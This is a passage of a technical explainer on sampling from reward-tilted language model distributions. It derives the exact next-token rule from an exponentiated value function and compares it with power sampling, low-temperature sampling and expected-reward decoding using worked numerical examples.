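# Sampling from a reward-tilted language model one token at a time: why it needs a value function, and whether that is planning

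## Conditioning a language model on a score for the whole text

A reward-tilted language model is a probability distribution over texts that adjusts an ordinary language model's probabilities according to how well each finished text scores on some measure of quality. Texts with higher scores become more likely relative to texts with lower scores, while texts with equal scores keep their original proportions. The distribution matters because it is the exact optimum of an objective that developers commonly use when they apply reinforcement learning to a language model after its initial training. It is awkward to sample from because the score depends on the whole text, but a language model writes one token at a time and does not go back.

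### Texts, probabilities and rewards

A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. A language model takes the prefix (the prompt together with the tokens written so far) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. For a finished text $x=(x_1,\dots,x_T)$ the probability is the product of these:

$$p_0(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_0(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

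where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. (The prompt is part of every prefix, and the notation leaves it out.) If the first token has probability 0.2, the second has probability 0.5 given the first, and the third has probability 0.1 given both, then the three-token text has probability 0.01. Generation runs the same rule forwards: draw a token, append it, draw the next, and stop at a special end token. The subscript 0 marks the base model, meaning the language model before any reward enters.

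A reward is a function $r$ that assigns a number to a finished text. Often, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, so that the difference between its scores for the two responses predicts which one the annotators prefer. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes this as the dominant approach to shaping a model's behaviour. For mathematics and code, the reward can instead come from a program that checks the answer and returns 1 or 0. In both cases the reward applies only to the complete response, so half a proof has no reward yet.

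### The objective and its maximiser

If a single text has the highest reward, the distribution that maximises expected reward alone puts all its probability on that text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that a better reward function or a more thorough search would not prevent it, since even a perfect reward has the same kind of optimum.

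The usual remedy is to charge for departures from the base model. For any candidate distribution $q$ over texts, the KL-regularised objective is

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The reward temperature $\beta>0$ sets how much the reward must increase to justify a given divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more weight. The formula is still commonly used. For example, *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) starts from it, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise.

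The maximiser has a closed form. Multiply the base model's probability of each text by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescale:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

This is the tilted distribution. The constant $Z$, the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to one, and it equals the average of $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ over texts that the base model writes. To see that $p^*$ is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$. Put that into the objective, and the base model's probabilities cancel:

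$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}+\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $q=p^*$. So the tilted distribution is the unique maximiser, the best attainable value is $\beta\log Z$, and any other distribution falls short by $\beta$ times its divergence from $p^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity in this form. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also gives it, but its $\beta$ is the inverse of the $\beta$ used here.

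A toy case shows the effect of the temperature. Suppose the base model could write only three texts.

| Text | Base probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.739 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.201 | 0.138 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.837 |

At $\beta=1$ the common, mediocre text A is still the most likely, but at $\beta=0.25$ the rare, good text C is. Raising a text's reward by $\beta$ multiplies its odds relative to any other text by $e\approx2.72$. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because the constant cancels against $Z$. A text with probability zero under the base model keeps probability zero however high its reward.

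### The Bayesian reading

The formula for $p^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, a prior times a likelihood divided by a normalising constant. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret it as Bayesian inference, in which the base model is the prior over texts, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and the tilted distribution is the posterior.

To make this literal, they introduce a yes/no variable $O$ with $P(O=1\mid x)=e^{r(x)}$, absorbing $\beta$ into the reward. A probability cannot exceed one, so rewards must be zero or less. This is easy to arrange when the reward has an upper bound, because subtracting the bound from every reward doesn't change $p^*$. Then $P(O=1)=Z$, and conditioning the base model on $O=1$ gives exactly the tilted distribution. In their example, $r(x)$ is the log probability that the text $x$ is inoffensive, so the tilted distribution is the base model conditioned on its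 text being inoffensive.

Variational inference approximates an intractable posterior by searching a tractable family of distributions for the member with the smallest KL divergence from it. By the identity above, raising $J(q)$ is equivalent to lowering $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$, so training a network on the KL-regularised objective is variational inference over the family of distributions the network can represent. Because the divergence is never negative, $J(q)/\beta$ is a lower bound on $\log Z$, called the evidence lower bound.

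Korbak and colleagues use this interpretation mainly to separate choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. A tuned model can go wrong because the reward describes the wrong target, or because training has not brought the model close to the right one, and the two problems need different fixes.

Calling $O$ "evidence" is a loose use of the word, though. The algebra holds whatever the terms are called, but for an arbitrary score nobody observes $O$, which is introduced by exponentiating the reward. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account helps little in choosing settings such as $\beta$. They also concede that it does not explain a pattern in earlier experiments, where expected reward grew roughly as the square root of the divergence from the base model. Whether one should want a posterior, rather than the single best output every time, depends partly on whether one thinks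 of a language model as a predictor or as an agent.

### Yes/no properties

With a yes/no property the Bayesian language stops being a metaphor. Let $b(x)=1$ if the text has the property and 0 if it lacks it, and set the reward to 0 in the first case and $-\infty$ in the second. Then $e^{r(x)/\beta}=b(x)$ at any temperature, and

$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,b(x)}{Z}=p_0(x\mid b=1),\qquad Z=P(b=1).$$

This is ordinary conditioning. If a chatbot must never swear, every text containing a curse gets probability zero and the others keep their relative probabilities. $Z$ is now the probability that a text sampled from the base model satisfies the constraint. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) explains that, of all the distributions that always satisfy the constraint, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

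A checker that returns 1 or 0 gives something slightly different, since failing texts lose only a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ relative to passing ones. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that the tilted distribution tends to the conditional one as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, and they work out the gap exactly. If a share $a$ of the base model's texts pass, the share of failing texts under the tilted distribution is

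$$\frac{(1-a)\,e^{-1/\beta}}{a+(1-a)\,e^{-1/\beta}}.$$

$\beta$ has to be smaller when success is rarer. If half of the base model's answers pass, then at $\beta=0.1$ about one in 22,000 of the tilted model's answers fails. If only one in a million of the base model's answers passes, about 98% of the tilted model's answers fail at the same $\beta$, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 reduces that to 0.2%.

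If $\beta$ is exactly zero, as some developers set it, every distribution over correct answers maximises the objective equally well, including one that repeats a single answer forever. The objective then gives no reason to prefer the conditional distribution. Kruszewski and colleagues measured the effect of removing the penalty on theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Training without it, using a variant of the widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO, raised the success rate of single attempts from 55.3% to 70.0% but lowered the share of theorems proved at least once in 256 attempts from 86.5% to 81.0%. With $\beta=0.1$ the two figures were 60.7% and 87.0%, so the penalty preserved the range of proofs but gave up much of the gain in accuracy. This is only one benchmark, but the direction of the results is what we would expect from the algebra.

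### A target without a sampler

It is easy to compute $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ for a given text by running the base model over it to get $p_0(x)$, scoring it to get $r(x)$, and multiplying $p_0(x)$ by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. The ratio of two texts' probabilities under $p^*$ is also easy to compute, because $Z$ cancels. Drawing a text from $p^*$ is much harder. Kim and colleagues write that the conditional distribution is well defined but "not immediately associated with a sampler".

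The direct approach would be to list every text with its weight, add up the weights to get $Z$, and pick a text with probability proportional to its weight. This is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$, or roughly $10^{470}$, texts of just 100 tokens. $Z$ is an average over the base model's own texts, so a handful of samples gives a rough estimate when success is not too rare. Kruszewski and colleagues used four per problem in their training method and saw no clear benefit from 128. But knowing $Z$ would not make the direct approach feasible, because for a yes/no property $Z$ only measures how common good texts are and does not identify any of them.

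Training can get around the difficulty, but only approximately. The other way is to leave the base model unchanged and use more computation during generation. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface and so cannot retrain.

The simplest method of the second kind is rejection sampling, which draws complete texts from the base model until one qualifies. For a yes/no property, the accepted texts follow $p^*$ exactly. For a graded reward $r(x)$ with upper bound $r_{\max}$, the method accepts each text $x$ with probability $e^{(r(x)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, and the accepted texts again follow the tilted distribution.

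This method can require a very large number of drafts. If a fraction $a$ of the base model's texts qualify, it needs $1/a$ drafts on average for each text it delivers. When one text in a million qualifies, that is a million drafts, or half a billion tokens at 500 tokens per draft. Even after a million drafts, there is still a 37% chance that none qualifies, and a 95% chance of success takes about three million. Graded rewards can also require many drafts. In the three-text example above, the method accepts about one draft in 6 at $\beta=1$ and one in 84 at $\beta=0.25$.

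Kim and colleagues relate the expected number of drafts to the distance between the target and the base model. For a yes/no property, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_0)=-\log a$, so the expected number of drafts is the exponential of the divergence. If one draft in a million has the property, the divergence is 13.8, and each further unit multiplies the expected number of drafts by 2.72. Rejection sampling is therefore practical only when the base model already does nearly what one wants.

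Much of that computation is wasted. A draft may have lost any chance of qualifying by its third token, but the method still generates the other 497 before discarding it. Steering each token as the model writes it would take far less computation, but crude steering distorts the result. Suppose the property is that a certain word never appears. Removing the word from the options at every step produces only qualifying texts, but Kim and colleagues note that it generally produces them in the wrong proportions. The task is to choose each token once, without discarding or revising drafts, so that the finished texts have exactly the probabilities $p^*(x)$.

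## Deriving the exact next-token rule

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the tilted distribution, so we can estimate the right next-token probabilities by generating many texts, keeping the accepted ones and counting how often each token comes first. Algebra gives the same answer without generating any texts, but counting makes it easier to see why.

Suppose the base model begins with token A (probability 0.8) or token B (probability 0.2) and then writes an ending that is either good or bad. A good ending follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. The reward is 1 for a good ending and 0 for a bad one, and $\beta=0.5$, so $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is $e^2\approx7.389$ for a text with a good ending and 1 for a text with a bad one.

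Rejection sampling then keeps every good draft and keeps a bad one with probability $e^{-2}\approx0.135$. Of 1,000 drafts, about 800 begin with A. About 80 of those are good, and about 97 of the 720 bad ones survive, so about 177 are accepted in total. About 200 drafts begin with B, and about 183 of them are accepted. B therefore begins 51% of the accepted texts but only 20% of the drafts. Its share rises even though the reward depends only on the ending, because 91% of the drafts that begin with B survive, compared with 22% of those that begin with A.

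### Summing over continuations

Write $s$ for a prefix and $sa$ for that prefix followed by the token $a$. Under the tilted distribution, the probability of a prefix is the total probability of all the finished texts that begin with it:

$$p^*(s)=\sum_{x\text{ begins with }s}p^*(x)=\frac1Z\sum_{x\text{ begins with }s}p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Every text in this sum shares the prefix, so $p_0(x)=p_0(s)\,p_0(x\mid s)$, and the factor $p_0(s)$ comes out of the sum. What remains inside is an average over the base model's continuations:

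$$p^*(s)=\frac{p_0(s)\,W(s)}{Z},\qquad W(s)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0(\cdot\mid s)}\!\left[e^{r(x)/\beta}\right].$$

$W$ is the exponentiated value of the prefix. For a finished text, there is nothing left to average, so $W(x)=e^{r(x)/\beta}$. For the prompt alone, the average runs over all texts, so $W=Z$.

The probability of the next token is the probability of the longer prefix divided by the probability of the shorter one. $Z$ cancels:

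$$p^*(a\mid s)=\frac{p^*(sa)}{p^*(s)}=p_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{W(sa)}{W(s)}.$$

Since $W(s)$ is the same for every candidate token, the rule is to multiply each candidate's base probability by the exponentiated value of the prefix it would create, and rescale the results. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) states the rule in this form. The rescaling requires a sum over the vocabulary instead of over all possible texts.

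In the example, $W(A)=0.9\times1+0.1\times7.389=1.639$ and $W(B)=0.1\times1+0.9\times7.389=6.750$. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 1.311 for A and 1.350 for B. These add up to $Z=2.661$, so B's probability is $1.350/2.661=0.507$, which matches the count of accepted drafts. Applying the same rule to the ending raises the chance of a good ending from 0.1 to 0.451 after A, and from 0.9 to 0.985 after B.

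When we multiply the token probabilities along a whole text, each $W$ in a numerator cancels with the same $W$ in the next denominator, leaving only the last numerator and the first denominator. Their ratio is $e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$, so the product is exactly $p^*(x)$.

| Text | Base model | Exact rule | Visible reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 0.080 | 0.222 | 0.361 |
| A, bad ending | 0.720 | 0.271 | 0.439 |
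| B, good ending | 0.180 | 0.500 | 0.197 |
| B, bad ending | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| All good endings | 26% | 72% | 56% |

The last column shows a sampler that reweights each token only by the reward already visible. No reward is visible at the first token, so the sampler leaves A at 0.8 and B at 0.2 and corrects only the ending. It produces good endings 56% of the time, compared with 72% under the exact rule. It also distorts the ratio between the two good texts. They have the same reward, so the one that begins with B should stay 2.25 times as likely as the other, as in the base model. The exact rule keeps this ratio, but this sampler changes it to 0.55. Kim and colleagues found the same fault in striking out a forbidden word at every step.

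If $W$ were available, it would remove most of the waste in rejection sampling. Rohatgi and colleagues compare rejecting whole texts with rejecting single tokens. The number of tries needed per text depends on the largest factor by which the tilt raises the probability of any text, and the number needed per token depends on the largest such factor for any token. If no token's probability more than doubles, a text of 100 tokens could still become $2^{100}$ times as likely. Whole-text rejection would then need about $2^{100}$ tries, whereas token-level rejection would need about two per token.

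### Working backwards from the end

$W$ obeys a simple recursion. To average over all continuations of a prefix, one can average over the next token and then over whatever follows it:

$$W(s)=\sum_a p_0(a\mid s)\,W(sa).$$

The reward gives the values at finished texts, and the recursion works backward from them one token at a time to the prompt. In the example this takes one step, $0.8\times1.639+0.2\times6.750=2.661$. With a real vocabulary, the number of prefixes grows exponentially with length, so developers replace $W$ with a trained network. The recursion also assumes that the model chooses every token, so text it does not choose, such as a tool's output or a user's reply, has to be treated differently.

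Logarithms put the recursion on the same scale as the reward. With the soft value $V(s)=\beta\log W(s)$, it becomes

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a p_0(a\mid s)\,e^{V(sa)/\beta},\qquad V(x)=r(x)\ \text{for a finished text.}$$

This is the soft Bellman equation. In reinforcement learning, a Bellman equation relates the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it. One version takes the average over the possible next steps, and another takes the maximum. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, show that the soft version covers both: it approaches the average as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. In terms of $V$, the next-token rule is

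$$p^*(a\mid s)=p_0(a\mid s)\,e^{(V(sa)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

Cohen and colleagues call $V(sa)-V(s)$ the advantage of the token. A token with a positive advantage raises the value, so its probability goes up. In the Bayesian reading, where $O=1$ stands for success and rewards are zero or less, $W(s)$ is the probability of success given the prefix, and the advantage divided by $\beta$ is how much adding the token changes the logarithm of that probability.

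The example shows how much depends on the temperature.

| β | V(A) | V(B) | Probability of B | Good endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 99.99% |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 100% |

In the bottom row, both soft values go to 1 because a good ending is possible after either token, but the sampler still treats A and B differently. The rule divides the difference between the values by $\beta$, and as $\beta$ shrinks, the difference shrinks at the same rate. The result tends to $\log 9$, since a good ending is nine times as likely after B as after A. This limit is the yes/no case, in which B's share is $0.18/0.26$, the proportion of good base-model texts that begin with B. Rohatgi and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing $W$ with the usual optimal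 value function, which scores a prefix by its best possible continuation and would rate A and B equal at every temperature.

The ordinary average reward, which many training methods estimate, also cannot replace $V$. If a sampler multiplies each first token's base probability by $e^{\bar r/\beta}$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward after that token (0.1 for A, 0.9 for B), and then normalises, B's probability is 0.553 instead of 0.507. The probability of a good ending rises to 75%, compared with 72% under the exact rule, but the extra reward is smaller than the extra penalty for diverging from the base model. The KL-regularised objective is therefore 0.487, below the attainable 0.489.

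The loss is tiny in this example, but the mismatch is general. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) compares token-level targets built from ordinary advantages with the whole-text target. They agree only if the constants that rescale the token probabilities accumulate to the same total along every text. Replacing the ordinary advantages with soft values restores the agreement. In the example, the totals differ because the soft value exceeds the average reward by 0.147 after A but by only 0.055 after B. The excess is larger when the outcome after a prefix is more uncertain, because exponentiating before averaging gives extra weight to the better outcomes.

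### Why the value is unavoidable

So far $W$ has been sufficient: whoever has it can sample exactly. It is also necessary, in the following sense. Suppose that some sampler has exactly the right next-token probabilities, by whatever means. Take two candidate tokens $a$ and $b$ that the base model could write, and compare the sampler's odds between them with the base model's odds:

$$\frac{p^*(b\mid s)}{p^*(a\mid s)}\bigg/\frac{p_0(b\mid s)}{p_0(a\mid s)}=\frac{W(sb)}{W(sa)}.$$

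In the example, the exact odds of B against A are 1.03 and the base odds are 0.25. Their ratio is 4.12, which is $6.750/1.639$. Anyone who can see both sets of probabilities can compute this ratio and use it to check a sampler. If the sampler's probabilities give a different ratio, it is not sampling from the tilted distribution.

So no formula that uses only the base model's next-token probabilities can be right in general. Suppose the base model again gives A 0.8 and B 0.2 at a second prompt, but the endings are swapped, so that good ones usually follow A. The exact probability of B falls from 0.507 to 0.057, entirely because of what comes after the next token.

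Exact sampling at a single prefix requires only the ratios of $W$ between candidate tokens, so doubling $W(sa)$ for every $a$ would change nothing. If $W$ is the same for every candidate, the base probabilities are already correct, so the value matters only where the choice of token affects how the text is likely to end. The range of rewards and the temperature also limit the adjustment. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.5$, $W$ lies between 1 and 7.389, so the adjustment cannot change the odds between two candidates by more than a factor of 7.389.

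The requirement concerns the probabilities and leaves open how the sampler arrives at them, which matters for what one may conclude about a model. Rejection sampling never computes $W$ for any prefix, yet the first-token frequencies in its accepted texts reflect the ratio 4.12. A network could likewise give B the probability 0.507 without containing any separate quantity that corresponds to 1.639 or 6.750. Exact sampling does entail lookahead, in the sense that the probability of the present token depends on what can follow it.

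### Raising whole-text probabilities to a power

The reward need not come from an outside judge. Let it be the base model's own log-probability of the text, $r(x)=\log p_0(x)$. Then $e^{r(x)/\beta}=p_0(x)^{1/\beta}$, and the tilted distribution is

$$p^*(x)\propto p_0(x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac1\beta.$$

Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove this correspondence in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts is the case $\beta=1$, and raising them to the fourth power is the case $\beta=1/3$. The resulting power distribution favours texts that already have high probability under the base model. Karan and Du (2025) proposed it in *Reasoning with Sampling* to get better answers from a model without further training or a checker.

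Low-temperature sampling, a standard setting on most language models, looks similar but is not equivalent. It raises each next-token probability to the power $\alpha$ and rescales at every step. (The "temperature" here is $1/\alpha$, not the reward temperature $\beta$.) Karan and Du call the belief that the two are equivalent "a common misconception".

For example, suppose the base model begins with A (probability 0.4) or B (0.6), and that A has only one possible continuation while B has six equally likely ones. There are then seven possible texts, one with probability 0.4 and six with probability 0.1. Squaring these whole-text probabilities gives a weight of 0.16 to the first text and 0.01 to each of the others, so the power distribution begins with A in $0.16/0.22=73\%$ of cases. Squaring token by token compares $0.4^2=0.16$ with $0.6^2=0.36$, so it begins with A in only $0.16/0.52=31\%$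 of cases. Both procedures are meant to favour likely texts, but squaring token by token lowers the probability of the most likely text from 40% to 31%.

The next-token rule accounts for the gap. $W$ is here the average probability of the finished text, which is 0.4 after A and 0.1 after B. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.16 against 0.06, and hence 73%. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, separate the part of this value that is visible from the part that is not:

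$$p^*(a\mid s)\propto p_0(a\mid s)^{\alpha}\,\zeta(sa),\qquad \zeta(sa)=\sum_{y}p_0(y\mid sa)^{\alpha},$$

where $y$ runs over the continuations of $sa$. The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling, and $\zeta$ is the correction for the future. After A it is 1, because the single continuation is certain. After B it is $6\times(1/6)^2=1/6$. At the last token of a text nothing remains to be written, $\zeta$ is 1 for every candidate, and the two methods coincide.

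Tomihari and Sato express the correction through the Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. For a distribution $q$ it is $H_\alpha(q)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_y q(y)^\alpha$, and for $n$ equally likely outcomes it equals $\log n$. The odds between two tokens under the power distribution differ from the odds under low temperature by the factor

$$\exp\!\big((1-\alpha)\,[H_\alpha(\text{after }a)-H_\alpha(\text{after }b)]\big).$$

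In the example, the entropies are 0 after A and $\log 6$ after B, so the factor is 6, and the odds of A against B rise from 0.44 to 2.67. If two tokens are equally likely under the base model, the power distribution gives more probability to the one whose continuations are more concentrated.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an even shorter argument that the methods differ. Low-temperature sampling divides by a new constant at every token, while the power distribution divides once, by a constant shared by all texts. They can agree only if the product of the per-token constants is the same for every text. Here that product is 0.52 for the text that begins with A and 0.087 for each of those that begin with B. Karan and Du had already shown the difference with their own two-token example. Its printed probabilities add up to 0.90, but rescaling them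 to 1 doesn't change the comparison. The first token in their example has a probability of 56% under the power distribution and 39% under low-temperature sampling.

The correction probably matters at relatively few tokens. According to *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026), the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a sparse set of points where the next token is very uncertain. This fits the rule, because when one candidate already has nearly all the probability, even a large ratio of values shifts little of it.

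Whether the correction improves answers is a separate question, and the evidence on it has shifted. Karan and Du approximated the power distribution with $\alpha=4$ by repeatedly rewriting part of a draft and accepting or rejecting each change according to the base model's probabilities. The table gives the share of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column shows results for the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics with GRPO.

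| Model | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Low temperature already provides most of the improvement over the base model, with almost no extra compute. Power sampling added another 3 to 8 points and, by the paper's estimate, generated 8.84 times as many tokens. Karan and Du attribute its advantage to "an implicit bias towards planning for future high likelihood tokens". The algebra supports only the weaker claim of lookahead, and only for a sampler whose outputs actually follow the power distribution.

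Existing samplers seem not to sample from the exact distribution in practice. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, examined three of them at realistic budgets. They found that Karan and Du's rewriting method turns into hill-climbing as $\alpha$ grows, accepting almost only drafts more probable than the last. Ji and colleagues estimate $\zeta$ by having the base model write several trial continuations of each candidate token, but the probabilities of long continuations differ so much that the most probable trial dominates the average.

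The third method, *Power-SMC* (2026), extends a population of partial texts and periodically copies those with high weights. With 64 partial texts and $\alpha=4$, Talwar and colleagues found that within 64 tokens the weights were so unequal that the population was equivalent to only about eight independent texts. By the end, the population had only six distinct prefixes. A cruder search that periodically keeps and duplicates the most likely partial texts largely reproduced the gains.

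Talwar and colleagues then tested the target itself by fine-tuning a model towards the power distribution. They started from low-temperature sampling, so training only had to learn the correction $\zeta$. The tuned model came much closer to the target than the samplers had, but it beat low-temperature sampling only where the base model was already reasonably suited to the task. This is rather strong evidence against attributing the earlier gains to accurate lookahead, though it comes from three small models and two benchmarks.

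The target can also be wrong for the purpose. Suppose three different solutions, each with probability 0.2, lead to the right answer, and one with probability 0.4 leads to a wrong answer. The right answer has probability 60% under the base model. Squaring the probabilities gives weights of $3\times0.04=0.12$ for the right answer and 0.16 for the wrong one, so the right answer's share falls to 43%. A majority vote over many samples would switch from right to wrong. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) traces losses of this kind in practice. With $\alpha=4$, voting became less accurate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points, even though power sampling can raise the total probability of correct solutions. Exact sampling would not fix this, because the reward is based on a text's own probability, which is only a proxy for whether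 the text is right.

### Other names for the same quantity

The next-token rule is older than language models, and several fields arrived at $W$ separately.

In a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states produces a series of observations. The standard algorithm for inferring the states passes a "backward message" from the end of the series to the beginning. The message at each state is the probability of all later observations given that state, and it obeys the same kind of recursion as $W$. In a language model, the prefix corresponds to the state, and the only observation is the success variable $O$ at the end of the text. *Posterior Inference and Soft Value Guidance in Sequential Models* (2025), a survey blog post, uses "backward message" for the soft value, which carries information about the end of the text back to the point where the next token is chosen.

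Probability theorists call this construction Doob's h-transform. It conditions a random process on where it ends up by multiplying each transition probability by $h(\text{next state})/h(\text{current state})$, where $h$ is the chance of ending in the desired set. Replacing $h$ with $W$ and transitions with tokens gives the next-token rule. The new transition probabilities add up to one because the function equals its own average one step later. Probabilists call this a martingale condition, and for $W$ it is the recursion. As the blog post notes, the same mathematics covers the guidance of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

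Some control problems penalize the controller for pushing a system away from its natural behaviour. Emanuel Todorov showed in the 2000s that if the penalty is a KL divergence, the exponential of minus the expected future cost under optimal control obeys a linear equation. He called this exponential the desirability of a state. With the base model as the natural behaviour and negative reward as the cost, desirability is $W$. Because the equation is linear, the recursion for $W$ is a plain weighted average, while the recursion for $V$ needs logarithms and exponentials.

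Monte Carlo researchers call functions like $W$ twist functions, because they twist a simple process towards a target. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) brought the term to language models, and cites Briers and colleagues (2010) and Whiteley and Lee (2014) for the general method. It allows any non-negative score of the finished text in place of $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. The optimal twist function then makes the distribution of prefixes correct at every length, and it equals $W$ up to a constant.

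The reinforcement-learning work reached language through machine translation. Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, started from an existing training method whose target gave each whole sentence a probability proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$, where $R$ measures similarity to a reference sentence and $\tau$ corresponds to $\beta$. To let training assign credit to individual token choices, they sought a separate target for each token that met two conditions. The token probabilities had to multiply to the whole-sentence target, and the score for ending a sentence had to equal the reward gained by ending it there. The second condition is needed because the first determines the scores only up to a constant at each prefix, the same freedom that leaves only ratios of $W$ determined.

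Dai and colleagues proved that a set of token scores meets both conditions if and only if it satisfies a backward recursion. This recursion is the soft Bellman equation of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, for which they cite Brian Ziebart's 2010 work. Their target contains no base model, so their sum over next tokens weights every token equally. Weighting the tokens by $p_0(a\mid s)$ instead gives the soft Bellman equation for the tilted distribution. This equation is also one half of an exact correspondence between next-token models and energy-based models, which score whole texts.

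Dai and colleagues acknowledged that the 2018 proposition characterised the scores but did not give their values. To get values, they trained a network to satisfy the recursion approximately. They made this easier by giving the network the reference sentence, which the translation model could not see.

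## Estimating the value of an unfinished text

Computing the exponentiated value $W$ of a prefix by listing every continuation is infeasible, and even sampling some of them takes a lot of compute. A sampler that tries 16 continuations for each of 20 candidate tokens at each step of a 500-token text would generate 160,000 continuations. Most methods therefore train a prefix scorer, a network that takes an unfinished text and estimates its value in one pass. Developers must choose which quantity the scorer should estimate. Since rewards exist only for finished texts, they must also find labels to train it on.

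### The choice of target

For a yes/no property, the target is the chance that the finished text will have the property if the base model writes the rest. This chance is $W$, so multiplying the next-token probabilities by it gives exact conditioning. For a graded reward, the exact target is again $W$ or, equivalently, the soft value $V$. Many methods instead estimate the average reward under the base model,

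$$\bar r(s)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0(\cdot\mid s)}[r(x)],$$

which is easier to learn because the rewards themselves can serve as labels.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, take this last course. Their method leaves the base model unchanged and samples each token from

$$q(a\mid s)\propto p_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\bar r(sa)/\beta}.$$

This rule is the exact solution to a different problem. At each prefix separately, it maximises the expected gain in average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence for that one token:

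$$\sum_a q(a\mid s)\,\big[\bar r(sa)-\bar r(s)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Mudgal and colleagues call this formulation "more restrictive" than the whole-text one. It values each token as if the base model would write the rest of the text.

In the earlier example with tokens A and B, using the average reward cost very little, because both rules favoured B. They can also disagree about which token is better. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write a safe token or a risky one. The safe token always leads to a reward of 0.5. The risky one leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to 0. At $\beta=0.2$,

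$$W(\text{safe})=e^{2.5}=12.2,\qquad W(\text{risky})=0.4\,e^{5}+0.6=60.0,$$

so the exact rule chooses the risky token $60.0/72.1=83\%$ of the time. The expected-reward rule compares $e^{2.5}=12.2$ with $e^{0.4/0.2}=7.4$ and chooses it 38% of the time. The disagreement grows as $\beta$ shrinks.

| β | V(safe) | V(risky) | Risky token, exact rule | Risky token, expected-reward rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
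| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 51% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 57% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 83% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 98% | 27% |

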